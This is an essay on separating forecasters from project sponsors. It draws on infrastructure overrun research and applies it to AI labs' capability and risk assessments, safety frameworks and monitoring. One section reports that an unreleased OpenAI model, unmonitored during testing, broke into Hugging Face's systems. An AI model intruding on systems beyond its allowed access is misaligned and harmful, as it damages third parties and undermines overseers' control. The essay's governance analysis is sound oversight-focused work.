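# Independent cost and capability forecasts for AI labs: separating the people who estimate from the people who want approval

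## Where the advice to fire the forecaster comes from

AI labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train large AI models, use forecasts to decide what to build, fund and release. They forecast what a training run or data centre will cost, what the finished model will be able to do, and how much harm it might cause. Many of these forecasts come from people who benefit if the project is approved. Independent forecasting means getting the estimates from people with no stake in the decision. Most of the evidence for this practice comes from railway, dam, tunnel and bridge projects, where researchers have compared budgets with final costs for decades. The slogan for this advice, "fire the forecaster", also comes from research on those projects.

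A forecast here is an estimate of a future cost, ability, benefit or risk on which somebody will base a decision. Suppose a builder proposes to replace a family's kitchen and puts the price at 20,000 dollars. The builder is the sponsor, the person or team that proposes a project and wants it approved. The builder also has a stake in approval, which is anything a forecaster gains or loses depending on whether the project goes ahead. The builder's stake is the contract, but a stake can also be pay, shares, a career, future work, a reputation or a cause the forecaster believes in. A surveyor who charges the family the same fee whether or not they order the kitchen has no such stake, unless the surveyor hopes the builder will send more customers. If the surveyor has no stake and the builder cannot choose, pay, overrule or dismiss the surveyor, the surveyor's figure is an independent forecast,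 though it may still be wrong.

### A slogan about the weather

Writers on large projects trace the advice to fire the forecaster to page 146 of *Animal Spirits* (2009), a book on psychology in the economy by George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. In an excerpt that the consulting firm McKinsey published, Akerlof and Shiller argue that share prices swing too widely to fit textbook theory, which treats a share price as a prediction of the company's future dividends or earnings, discounted to the present. The real value of the US stock market rose more than fivefold between 1920 and 1929 and lost the whole gain by 1932. It rose almost eightfold between 1982 and 2000, then halved by 2008. Dividends and earnings moved far less. They compare anyone who still believes the theory to a weather forecaster in a town with steady temperatures who announces 150°F for one day and –100°F for another. "Even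 if he has the mean right," they write, "he should be fired." They use the same comparison for the price of oil.

Their complaint is about variance. If P is the best possible forecast of a later value V, then V = P + e, where the error e is uncorrelated with P, so Var(V) = Var(P) + Var(e). A good forecast therefore varies less than the value it forecasts, but share prices vary more. The forecaster in the passage represents the theory that share prices are the best possible forecasts of later value, and firing him means rejecting that theory. The passage doesn't describe a forecaster who is too optimistic or who benefits from approval.

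A railway budget goes wrong differently from a weather forecast. The mean squared error of a set of estimates equals the square of their bias (the average error) plus the variance of their errors. The weather forecaster has an enormous variance but no bias, whereas sponsors' budgets are biased because they repeatedly come out too low.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects who was then at Oxford's business school, applied the advice to his own field. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg 2009) says that economists had begun to discuss the necessity of "firing the forecaster", citing page 146 of Akerlof and Shiller. It adds that this might be too lenient for infrastructure, where some forecasters deserved to be sued and a few perhaps imprisoned. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2012) repeats the citation, calls the advice prudent for major investments,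 and again adds lawsuits, as well as prosecution for deliberate deception. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester 2021) attributes the recommendation to Akerlof and Shiller themselves, saying that they suggest firing the forecaster "when forecasts are very wrong and the consequences severe".

The published excerpt contains no such proposal. It does discuss overconfidence and corruption elsewhere as two of the forces that move an economy, so Flyvbjerg's use of the phrase does not conflict with the spirit of the book. But the case for firing biased project forecasters is his and depends on his evidence. The kind of error also affects the remedy. If a forecaster's estimates vary widely but are right on average, a decision maker can reduce the error by averaging many of them, which would not help if they all erred in the same direction.

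### Fools and frauds

Flyvbjerg offers two explanations for skewed forecasts. One is optimism bias, in which the forecaster underestimates cost, time and risk, or overestimates benefit, and believes the result. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which the forecaster deliberately shades the estimate to win approval. Flyvbjerg also calls the two kinds of forecaster fools and liars, blunter terms he borrows from the essayist Nassim Taleb.

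The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed a theory of why honest planners make forecasting errors. Planners tend to take an inside view, basing their forecast on the details of their own case. They seldom take the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. The standard example comes from Kahneman's own experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team members guessed that the work would take another 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. He already knew this when he gave his own optimistic guess a few minutes earlier. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

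Deliberate bias in forecasts is harder to document, because people who distort a forecast rarely tell researchers, but two sets of interviews come close. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, reported that planners had revised forecasts repeatedly until their superiors were satisfied. One described raising ridership estimates and lowering cost estimates for an elected official who wanted a federal grant. When the finished line disappointed, the official told the press that he had relied on his staff's forecasts. In Britain, Flyvbjerg and the engineering consultancy Cowi interviewed officials, planners and consultants in 2004. A local authority planner said that planners often know the real costs, but that councillors do not want to hear them because high costs reduce the chance of national money. Another interviewee said of the approval stage, "It's all about passing the test". The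 British interviews are not fully independent confirmation, because Wachs had supervised Flyvbjerg's doctoral studies, but they cover different people in a different country.

The interviews also show why ordinarily honest people can keep shading their estimates. Cities compete for the same national fund, and a city that corrects its estimates while the others do not will lose. In what Flyvbjerg calls the "survival of the un-fittest", the money goes to the projects with the most flattering estimates, which will later show the largest overruns and shortfalls.

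This is why Flyvbjerg thinks that better methods correct only honest errors. The outside view improves the forecasts of people who want to be right. In one experiment, new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84 percent of their peers. A second group first considered their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average self-rating was 20 percent lower. Those students had no reason to resist the correction, but a forecaster who needs a low number does, and any method can be gamed. Flyvbjerg therefore wants to change methods and incentives together. He writes that the fools should go back to school, because they will want to do better once they see their mistakes, and that only the frauds should lose their jobs and possibly face prosecution.

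In 2009 Flyvbjerg rejected optimism as the primary cause of inaccurate forecasts. Cost estimates had not improved in 70 years of data, or demand forecasts in 30, and he argued that professionals who were merely deceiving themselves would surely have learned by then. This argument is weaker than it looks, because learning needs feedback. Flyvbjerg himself reports in the 2012 article that forecasters, when asked for their record, typically reply that nobody has compared their forecasts with outcomes or that the figures are confidential. People who never see their errors can stay sincerely wrong for a whole career. Clients may also keep hiring consultants who are sincerely optimistic. By 2021 Flyvbjerg and Bester presented optimism and deliberate misrepresentation side by side. Their opening anecdote is about a chief executive whose high-speed line went over budget, and they diagnose him with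 optimism unless he skewed the figures on purpose.

Flyvbjerg acknowledges a grey area between the two, where forecasters suspect that their numbers are too optimistic and choose not to look further. He counts this as lying, but a remedy that depends on proving intent will miss it. Removing the forecaster's stake works without that proof, since it takes away the reason for not looking. It doesn't supply the outside view, because an outsider with nothing to gain can still build a forecast from the details of the case, as Kahneman's team did.

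### The record of 2,062 projects

A large body of statistical evidence shows that forecasts for public projects tend to be too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Bester collected data on 2,062 projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. The projects were bridges, buildings, bus rapid transit, dams, power plants, rail, roads and tunnels. For each one, they divided the actual cost or benefit by the estimate officials had used to approve construction, so a cost ratio of 1.40 means the project went 40 percent over budget after adjusting for inflation. Average cost overruns ranged from 24 percent for roads to 85 percent for dams. Forecasters did not overestimate cost or underestimate benefits on average for any of the eight project types, and their accuracy did not improve over time.

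The errors in cost and benefit forecasts multiply. Rail projects cost 1.40 times their estimate and delivered 0.66 times their forecast benefits, so their true ratio of benefit to cost was 0.66 / 1.40, or about 0.47, of the forecast ratio. The forecast ratio was therefore about 112 percent too high, and a line forecast to return 1.50 dollars of benefit for each dollar spent would have returned around 71 cents. Across project types, Flyvbjerg and Bester estimate that forecasts typically overstate the ratio by roughly 50 to 200 percent. They call such analysis worse than worthless, because officials believe it informs them.

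The lower end of that range looks too high for some project types. Road costs ran 24 percent over, and Flyvbjerg and Bester describe benefit estimates for roads as fairly accurate on average, so the overstatement should be not much more than 24 percent. The two calculations need not agree exactly, because an average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages. Across all project types, the weighted benefit ratio was 0.94, a shortfall of 6 percent, with the worst shortfalls in rail and bus rapid transit. The evidence that costs run over is much stronger than the evidence that benefits fall short.

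Flyvbjerg and Bester list several limits of their data. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects had data on both cost and benefit, though the same tests on that subset gave similar results. The benefit samples are small for most project types. Benefits usually mean those of the first year, because later figures hardly exist. The researchers took every project with usable records and discarded about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data as unreliable. They think this makes their results conservative, since managers of bad projects have reason to withhold their records.

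Another limit of the data has the opposite effect. They cover only approved projects, and choosing which projects to approve can produce overruns even when the estimates are honest. Suppose ten projects will each cost 100, and an unbiased estimator prices them with random errors whose standard deviation is 20. If officials build whichever looks cheapest, its estimate will average about 69, and the project will run some 45 percent over it. Flyvbjerg and Bester mention this selection effect and say that it is hard, sometimes impossible, to remove. So even a forecaster with no stake in approval would show overruns on the projects that went ahead, and a lab or ministry that fired that forecaster would be punishing them for its own habit of picking the lowest estimate.

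Flyvbjerg and Bester also do not compare forecasters who had a stake with forecasters who had none. Their data on 2,062 projects show that estimates are biased in the direction that favours approval, but not whether independent forecasters produce less biased ones.

### What Flyvbjerg would change

Flyvbjerg and Bester propose four reforms. They would statistically adjust every forecast for the errors found in comparable finished projects, a method called reference class forecasting, which Britain and Denmark have made compulsory for some public investments. They would give forecasters "skin in the game" by rewarding accuracy and penalizing inaccuracy, and they cite recent lawsuits against traffic forecasters as a harsh version of this. Independent auditors, free of political motives and open to outside scrutiny, would check that the corrections and incentives work. Finally, they would fit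 cost-benefit analysis to what they call the messy, nonexpert character of democratic decisions, using it as one input among several.

A forecaster can have skin in the game without having a stake in whether a project is approved. A bonus that depends on how closely the estimate matches the outcome rewards accuracy, whereas a bonus that depends on the launch gives the forecaster a reason to favor approval. If the same person has both incentives, the arrangement works only if the reward for accuracy outweighs the reward for approval.

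None of the four reforms takes the original estimate away from the sponsor. Flyvbjerg recommends doing so in the 2009 article, which proposes moving cost-benefit analysis from promoters to a more neutral body, such as the Treasury, and having national audit offices review the forecasts. He also suggests that large projects should proceed only if private financiers will put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. Lenders with their own money at risk would commission their own forecasts. The 2012 article describes one such case, in which an investor ordered a review of a rail project's passenger forecast and then declined to invest.

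The slogan thus covers three measures that act at different times and on different people.

Taken literally, the advice is to dismiss a forecaster after a failure. Dismissal comes late, because a dam's true cost may not be known for a decade, and the replacement faces the same incentives. It also requires a fair test of failure, and a single overrun is not enough. Suppose a forecaster states costs at the 80 percent level, meaning that the final bill has an 80 percent chance of staying within the figure. Even if those odds are exactly right, one project in five will go over, and the chance of at least one overrun in five unrelated projects is 1 – 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. An employer that fires people for overruns will lose most of its honest forecasters and teach the rest to pad their estimates. Dismissal makes sense for a long record of errors in the same direction, or for proven deceit.

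Barring forecasters from voting on a decision removes the temptation to make the estimate justify their vote. But an engineer who has no vote on a launch and holds shares that will rise with it still has a strong reason to shade the estimate. The rule has another benefit, which is that experts can supply the estimate while the choice stays with people who answer for it. Flyvbjerg and Bester's fourth reform shows this benefit. They follow Kahneman here, who sided partly with the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic warned that the public will resist decisions by unelected experts.

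Giving the estimate to someone without a stake directly changes the forecaster's motive before the money is committed. It is the only one of the three that yields an independent forecast, and it requires no finding of guilt, since even an honest forecaster who works for the sponsor can hand over the task. The drawback is that an outsider usually knows less about the project than the people closest to it, who have a stake.

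### The dispute over causes

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) disputed that bias explains overruns. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, they attacked the 2002 article in which Flyvbjerg and two co-authors first asked whether underestimates were errors or lies. They argued that this is a false choice that does not match how large works are procured, and that overruns come mainly from complexity and from changes in scope, as a project acquires features nobody had priced. They also objected that the sample of 258 transport projects was unrepresentative and that overruns were measured from the decision to build, when estimates are still rough. Overruns are smaller when measured from the later date at which a contractor signs.

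Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the right baseline depends on the purpose. The contract is the right starting point for judging a contractor, but testing whether officials knew what they were approving requires the figure they had at the time. They agreed that their sample was unrepresentative, as their 2002 article had already stated. They also noted that an earlier study by Love had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects even when measured from the contract, a higher share than the 86 percent they had found themselves. In response to the charge that they had posed a false choice between delusion and deception, they pointed out that they had described the two as complementary in 2009.

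On scope and complexity, they distinguish causes from root causes. Planners know that projects grow, tunnels meet bad rock and prices rise. If planners leave these out of every estimate, the omission is what needs explaining. This reply is convincing for someone deciding whether to approve a project, because growth that recurs in project after project is predictable on average, and an estimate without it is too low whatever the forecaster intended.

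A one-sided record of errors does not establish the forecasters' motives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest errors would scatter evenly around zero, and that the observed errors do not. But projects gain features more readily than they lose them, so forecasters who were neither deluded nor deceitful could produce the same record by estimating the cost of the design they were given. The evidence for deceit comes from interviews in which planners described shading their own figures. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui therefore went too far when they wrote that "no evidence at all" supports the causal claims of delusion and deception. However, the interviews do not show how much of the average overrun comes from shading, and outsiders cannot easily rework the underlying data because sources often insist on confidentiality.

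The debate continued in 2019 without much progress. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy, the psychologists' name for honest underestimation, rests on methodological artifacts, and they blamed a compulsion to theorise. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) replied in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era* that their critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered and corrected the other without saying so. The dispute matters less to the case for independent forecasting than to the case for firing forecasters. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also want decision makers to have better estimates of cost and risk before they commit. If they are right about what causes overruns, an independent estimator who allows for scope growth would still improve the decision, but a forecaster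 fired for the overrun would have reason to complain.

### The hiding hand

Long before the slogan existed, the economist Albert Hirschman raised the deeper objection that accurate forecasts might stop good projects. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. Planners had built it beside vast bamboo forests that were to supply its pulp, but soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The operators had to improvise. They found other kinds of timber that worked as well and started research into faster-growing bamboo, and the mill ended up with more varied raw material than anyone had planned.

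Hirschman concluded from such cases that planners generally underestimate the difficulties ahead. They also underestimate their own capacity to solve them, because creativity cannot be scheduled, and the two mistakes roughly cancel out. If the planners had known only the difficulties, they would never have begun. On this view, the sponsor's optimistic estimate is useful, and an independent forecaster who corrects it shows the decision maker the difficulties but not the planners' capacity to solve them.

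Flyvbjerg and Bester's data include projects whose extra benefits made up for their extra cost. The light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany cost 78 percent more than planned but produced 158 percent more benefit, so its benefit-cost ratio was about 45 percent better than forecast. Denmark's Great Belt road bridge ran 45 percent over budget and produced 90 percent more benefit, though its tolls had to help pay for the rail tunnel on the same crossing, which went 120 percent over. But in 80 percent of projects, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost. Flyvbjerg and Bester also tested whether a few great successes might make up for the many disappointments, as they can among start-up companies, and found that the disappointments outweighed the successes.

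Lavagnon Ika, one of Love's co-authors, studied 161 projects and reached a result more favourable to Hirschman. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that Ika had relied on supervisors' recollections, scored from 1 to 7, and had counted 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success. On that scale, random answers would produce a 57 percent success rate. This is a serious defect, and measured costs and benefits are better evidence than memory.

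Flyvbjerg and Bester's measure has a weakness that matters particularly for Hirschman, because it counts only first-year benefits of the kinds planners forecast, such as passengers. They reply that projects with weak starts rarely catch up. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, train passengers numbered 45 percent of the forecast for its opening year, and they had not reached that forecast after 20 years. Their reply addresses the concern about timing, but not benefits of a kind nobody had forecast, such as the varied timber supply at Karnaphuli.

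Still, the hiding hand is a poor argument for leaving estimates with the sponsor. The final results of past projects already reflect any solutions their builders found along the way, so a forecaster who starts from complete records of cost and benefit counts the projects that were rescued as well as those that failed. Hirschman's objection is strongest where such records are missing, or where a rare success can repay many failures. The 2,062 projects are public works and include no software or research ventures. An AI lab that expects one model to pay for several failed ones could fairly say that its odds differ from a railway's. It would then need a forecast of those odds, and its own staff have a stake in that forecast too.

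## Listing a lab's forecasts and who gains from each

A railway promoter wants a low cost estimate and a high passenger estimate from the first proposal to the final vote. An AI lab is harder to audit because its sponsors need different answers about the same model at different times. People raising money for a model gain if investors expect it to be very capable, while people trying to release it gain if reviewers conclude that it can do little harm. Both groups are often describing the same ability. For example, a model that finds security flaws by itself is valuable to a customer defending a network but also dangerous if an attacker uses it.

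The table lists the main forecasts. Labs publish parts of their safety procedures but little about who prepares their budgets, so the financial rows are based on how companies usually divide this work.

| Forecast | Decision it feeds | Who usually estimates | Who decides | Error that helps the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a training run | Whether to start the run, and how large to make it | The research and engineering teams that want it | Executives | Too low |
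| Cost of a data centre | Whether to build, lease or borrow | Infrastructure and finance staff, with suppliers | Executives, the board, lenders | Too low |
| Future revenue | Whether to invest, and at what price | Finance staff and executives | Investors | Too high |
| Future capability, as presented to investors | The same funding round | Researchers and executives | Investors | Too high, or too early |
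| Date a model will cross a capability threshold, as used in safety planning | When to pay for stronger safeguards | Safety and research staff | Executives | Too late |
| Dangerous capability of a finished model | Which safeguards the launch needs | In-house risk experts, sometimes with outside testers | The chief executive, alone or with a safety officer | Too low |
| Risk left after safeguards | Whether to launch | The same experts | The same executives | Too low |
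| Cost of a safeguard | Whether to require it | Engineers who would build or run it | Executives | Too high, if the sponsor wants to avoid it |

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. The table in effect lists the forecast date for crossing one twice, because an early date excites investors while a late date spares the launch team the expense of those safeguards.

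The computing power that safeguards use is easy to overlook. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, or word fragment, in its most capable training runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of computing power and described it as a fifth of the machine. If the 20 percent is measured against the unmonitored work, monitoring's share of the total is 0.2 / 1.2, or about a sixth. The difference is small here, but a team arguing against a safeguard has a reason to quote the larger figure for it and the smaller figure for the training run itself.

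The entries also hold only if somebody is seeking approval for a particular plan. A team bargaining over next year's budget for a project that is already safe from cancellation may prefer a high cost estimate. Whoever writes the list therefore has to start with the decision each estimate will inform, and an estimate that informs two decisions may need two entries.

### Defining optimism for each forecast

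A lab needs to define optimism separately for each forecast, whereas one definition was enough for the public works Flyvbjerg studied. Let e be the estimate minus the outcome. Let s be +1 if a higher estimate makes approval more likely and −1 if a lower estimate does. The product s × e measures how far the error favoured approval, and its average over many forecasts measures the forecaster's bias towards approval.

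Suppose a lab forecasts how a model will score on a 100-point test of hacking skill. It tells investors to expect 80 and its launch reviewers to expect 40, and the model scores 60. The raw errors are +20 and –20, which average zero, so the lab looks unbiased. But s is +1 for the funding round and –1 for the launch, so both forecasts were off by 20 points in the direction that favours approval.

General scepticism would not fix this. If a cautious executive cut every capability forecast by a quarter, the investors' figure would fall to 60, which is correct, but the reviewers' figure would fall to 30 and become less accurate. Somebody who thinks AI companies exaggerate may therefore be a good choice to check a fundraising forecast but a poor choice to check a launch forecast.

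Errors in dollars, months and test scores need a common scale before anyone can average them, for instance by dividing each by the usual size of error for that kind of forecast. The lab also has to record s in advance, because almost any error can look convenient for someone after the fact. A forecast that reaches two audiences needs a separate value of s for each.

### Who estimates and who decides

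Under the July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own subject experts assess its models and draft a risk report, in which they argue how dangerous the models are and whether the safeguards suffice. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will develop or release based on it.

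The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern Anthropic without holding a financial stake in it. The report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. So the officers who vote on the launch also judge the estimate, while the experts who draft it do not vote.

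Anthropic sets a much stricter standard for outside reviewers, with rules that don't cover the employees who write the report. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who conduct the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, must not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with it and similar firms.

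Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if the model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare the omissions significant, but the company determines whether the model has crossed the threshold. If its estimate is too low, it no longer has to have an outsider check that estimate. The trust can still request an outside review, a power it has had since April 2026, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

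Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A stake in the answer matters more when the evidence is subjective, because two honest experts could defend different answers and only one would suit the person with the stake.

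OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) divides the work differently. OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but by August the company was rewriting it. In the 2025 version, automated tests come first, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can rule on whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, so a higher rating takes more of the sponsor's time and money.

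The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and may do so without the group's participation. The same person appoints the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

This arrangement falls short of independence. The chief executive may not sponsor any particular launch, but answers for the company's growth and can choose the group's members, overrule them and decline to renew their terms. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an earlier account of a reorganisation at the company, the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the rotating terms as a balance between experience and fresh perspectives. The terms may well provide both, but they also make each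 member's place depend every year on the chief executive, whose decisions the group is supposed to inform.

Google DeepMind's procedure is less clear to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, credits DeepMind with extending its Frontier Safety Framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But the index could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It recommends that DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, commission an independent audit and clarify who has decision-making authority. Outsiders cannot tell whether the estimators report to the person who decides on a release if they don't know who that person is.

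The estimators' financial stakes are also unclear, because the shareholdings of individual risk assessors are not public. AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares, which tend to gain value when launches and funding rounds succeed. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework bars assessors from holding shares or specifies whether they report to managers responsible for a launch.

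Owning shares gives a person one reason for caution, because a disastrous launch could destroy their value. This protects the company better than it protects the public. A shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth, however much harm the model does to other people, and may gain from a successful launch within weeks. The shareholder's interests may be close enough to the public's for ordinary product failures, but not for the catastrophic risks that these policies exist to control.

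### An underestimate and an unwelcome finding

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 offers evidence for and against in-house estimates. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model. Constantin reported the explanation from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model in this way saves a lab computing power and time, but one mistake is not enough to establish a motive, and nothing in Pachocki's account suggests that the estimate was deliberately low.

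A second forecast also went wrong, though less obviously. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical abilities and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the update on August 18, 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says OpenAI already had preliminary evidence by then that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level.

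The company's staff then reached a conclusion that hurt its launch plans. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, further tests established that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. By then the company had paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and put its largest training run on hold.

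So estimators with a stake in the result can still report bad news, but two things weaken this example. OpenAI made the finding just after a public failure, when another underestimate would have been embarrassing. Investors and customers can also take a Critical rating as a sign that the model is exceptionally able, so the finding can help sales even if it hurts the model in a launch review. A fairer test would be a series of borderline ratings made when there had been no recent public failure, with outside testers rating the same models.

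### David Robinson's resignation

Estimates can also lean towards approval because the people making them are in a hurry. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, having written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story, identifies him as the former head of the safety team's transparency work. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care.

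Robinson objected to OpenAI's method as well as the timing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes him describing the method as releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

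The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a company can strengthen its practices every month and still release models faster than its staff can assess them. But the passages quoted in the press contain no accusation that anyone altered a report's findings, so they are weaker evidence of distortion than the interviews with transport planners, some of whom described changing their own numbers. Robinson had seen the process from inside for longer than most of his colleagues, but he also had an essay to publish and a resignation to justify, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

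Some support comes from the way labs measure capability. Testers try to elicit a model's full ability by giving it good tools and instructions and repeated attempts. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers with less time are likely to underestimate the model by more, and that error favors a launch.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in its October 2024 account of its first year under its own policy. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. One round of tests finished three days late because the teams wanted to improve their elicitation, and the company lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed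 work. A deadline set by the launch team can bias an estimate even if the estimator owns no shares and wants to be right.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A lab can use the same forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research to raise money and to plan for safety. It can also easily state that forecast in two ways that seem to disagree.

Suppose a lab tells its safety reviewers that its progress has not sped up. Its chief executive then tells investors that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, is a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

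Both statements can be true, because the October finding concerns the rate of progress and Kavukcuoglu's remark concerns what produced it. Suppose human researchers once raised the lab's score on an index of AI capability by 10 points a year. The easy ideas run out, so people now add only 6 points, and AI tools add the other 4. AI accounts for 40 percent of the year's gains, which is surely a major factor, but the index still rises by 10 points, so progress has not sped up.

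Anthropic's policy had the same ambiguity. Readers could not tell whether a threshold about doubling progress referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the former. Under the current definition, if ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by about 81, as much as two ordinary years. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. A lab in the 10-point example would be far below this part of the threshold, even if its executives emphasized AI's contribution.

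Each statement also suits its audience. A finding of no speed-up makes stronger safeguards seem less urgent, and a story about self-improving AI makes the company attractive to investors. A lab can avoid misleading either group by publishing the overall rate of progress with one estimate of AI's share of the gains, and giving every audience both figures.

### Outsiders with something to gain

Moving a forecast outside the lab removes the lab's stake, but many of the obvious outsiders have stakes of their own.

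Before buying shares in a lab, an investor gains from a low valuation and so has reason to doubt the lab's revenue forecast. After buying, the investor gains when others believe the forecast. A lender's incentives are steadier, because a loan earns the same interest whether the lab does fairly well or extremely well, and the lender loses money if the lab fails. Lenders therefore have reason to question high revenue forecasts and low cost forecasts, unless the staff who assess the loan earn bonuses for closing it.

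Chip suppliers gain when labs expect to need a lot of computing power. A supplier helping to price a data centre may therefore overestimate how many chips the lab needs and underestimate what each will cost to run. These errors push the total in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Safety organisations often have the opposite interest. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, and alarming findings help its cause. Its index gave no company an overall grade above C+. The seven experts who set the grades included the founders of Encode and Evitable, two other campaigning organisations. The institute publishes only the average of their grades, so readers cannot check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the rest.

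The institute's findings may still be true despite that stake. For example, it urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and anyone can confirm in OpenAI's framework that they have this power. The grades deserve more caution than the facts behind them because they depend on how the panel weighted each fact.

Organisations that test models for the labs face pressure towards both high and low estimates. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, introduces assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce who will work inside the company. The rules cover cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. An assessor may lean towards a high estimate out of concern about AI risk, but may also lean towards a low one to keep the lab's goodwill and get access to the next model, and these pressures may not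 cancel out.

Finally, some forecasters are publicly known for short timelines, the view that very powerful AI will arrive soon, and others for long ones. They may have no financial stake in a launch, but they can lose readers, donors or standing among their peers if they change their minds. Someone known for short timelines therefore has a reason to err toward early dates, which makes a fundraising forecast look better and a safety plan more cautious. The reverse is true of someone known for long timelines. A lab that can choose between the two can get the answer it wants without paying anyone to change it.

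## Choosing and paying a forecaster who has no stake

A lab that chooses its own forecaster can often get the forecast it wants, so the terms of the appointment matter at least as much as the forecaster's character. These terms include who appoints the forecaster, who pays, how long the job lasts, who can end it early and what work the forecaster may take afterwards. Any of them can leave the forecaster with a stake in approval. The best evidence on how to remove that stake comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in western India. Auditors measure existing pollution rather than make predictions, but they face the same temptation as forecasters whenever the client who hired them wants good news.

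### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly pollution audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

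The system still produced unreliable information, as regulators, auditors and factory owners all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a complete audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. An auditor who took every measurement at that price would have lost money.

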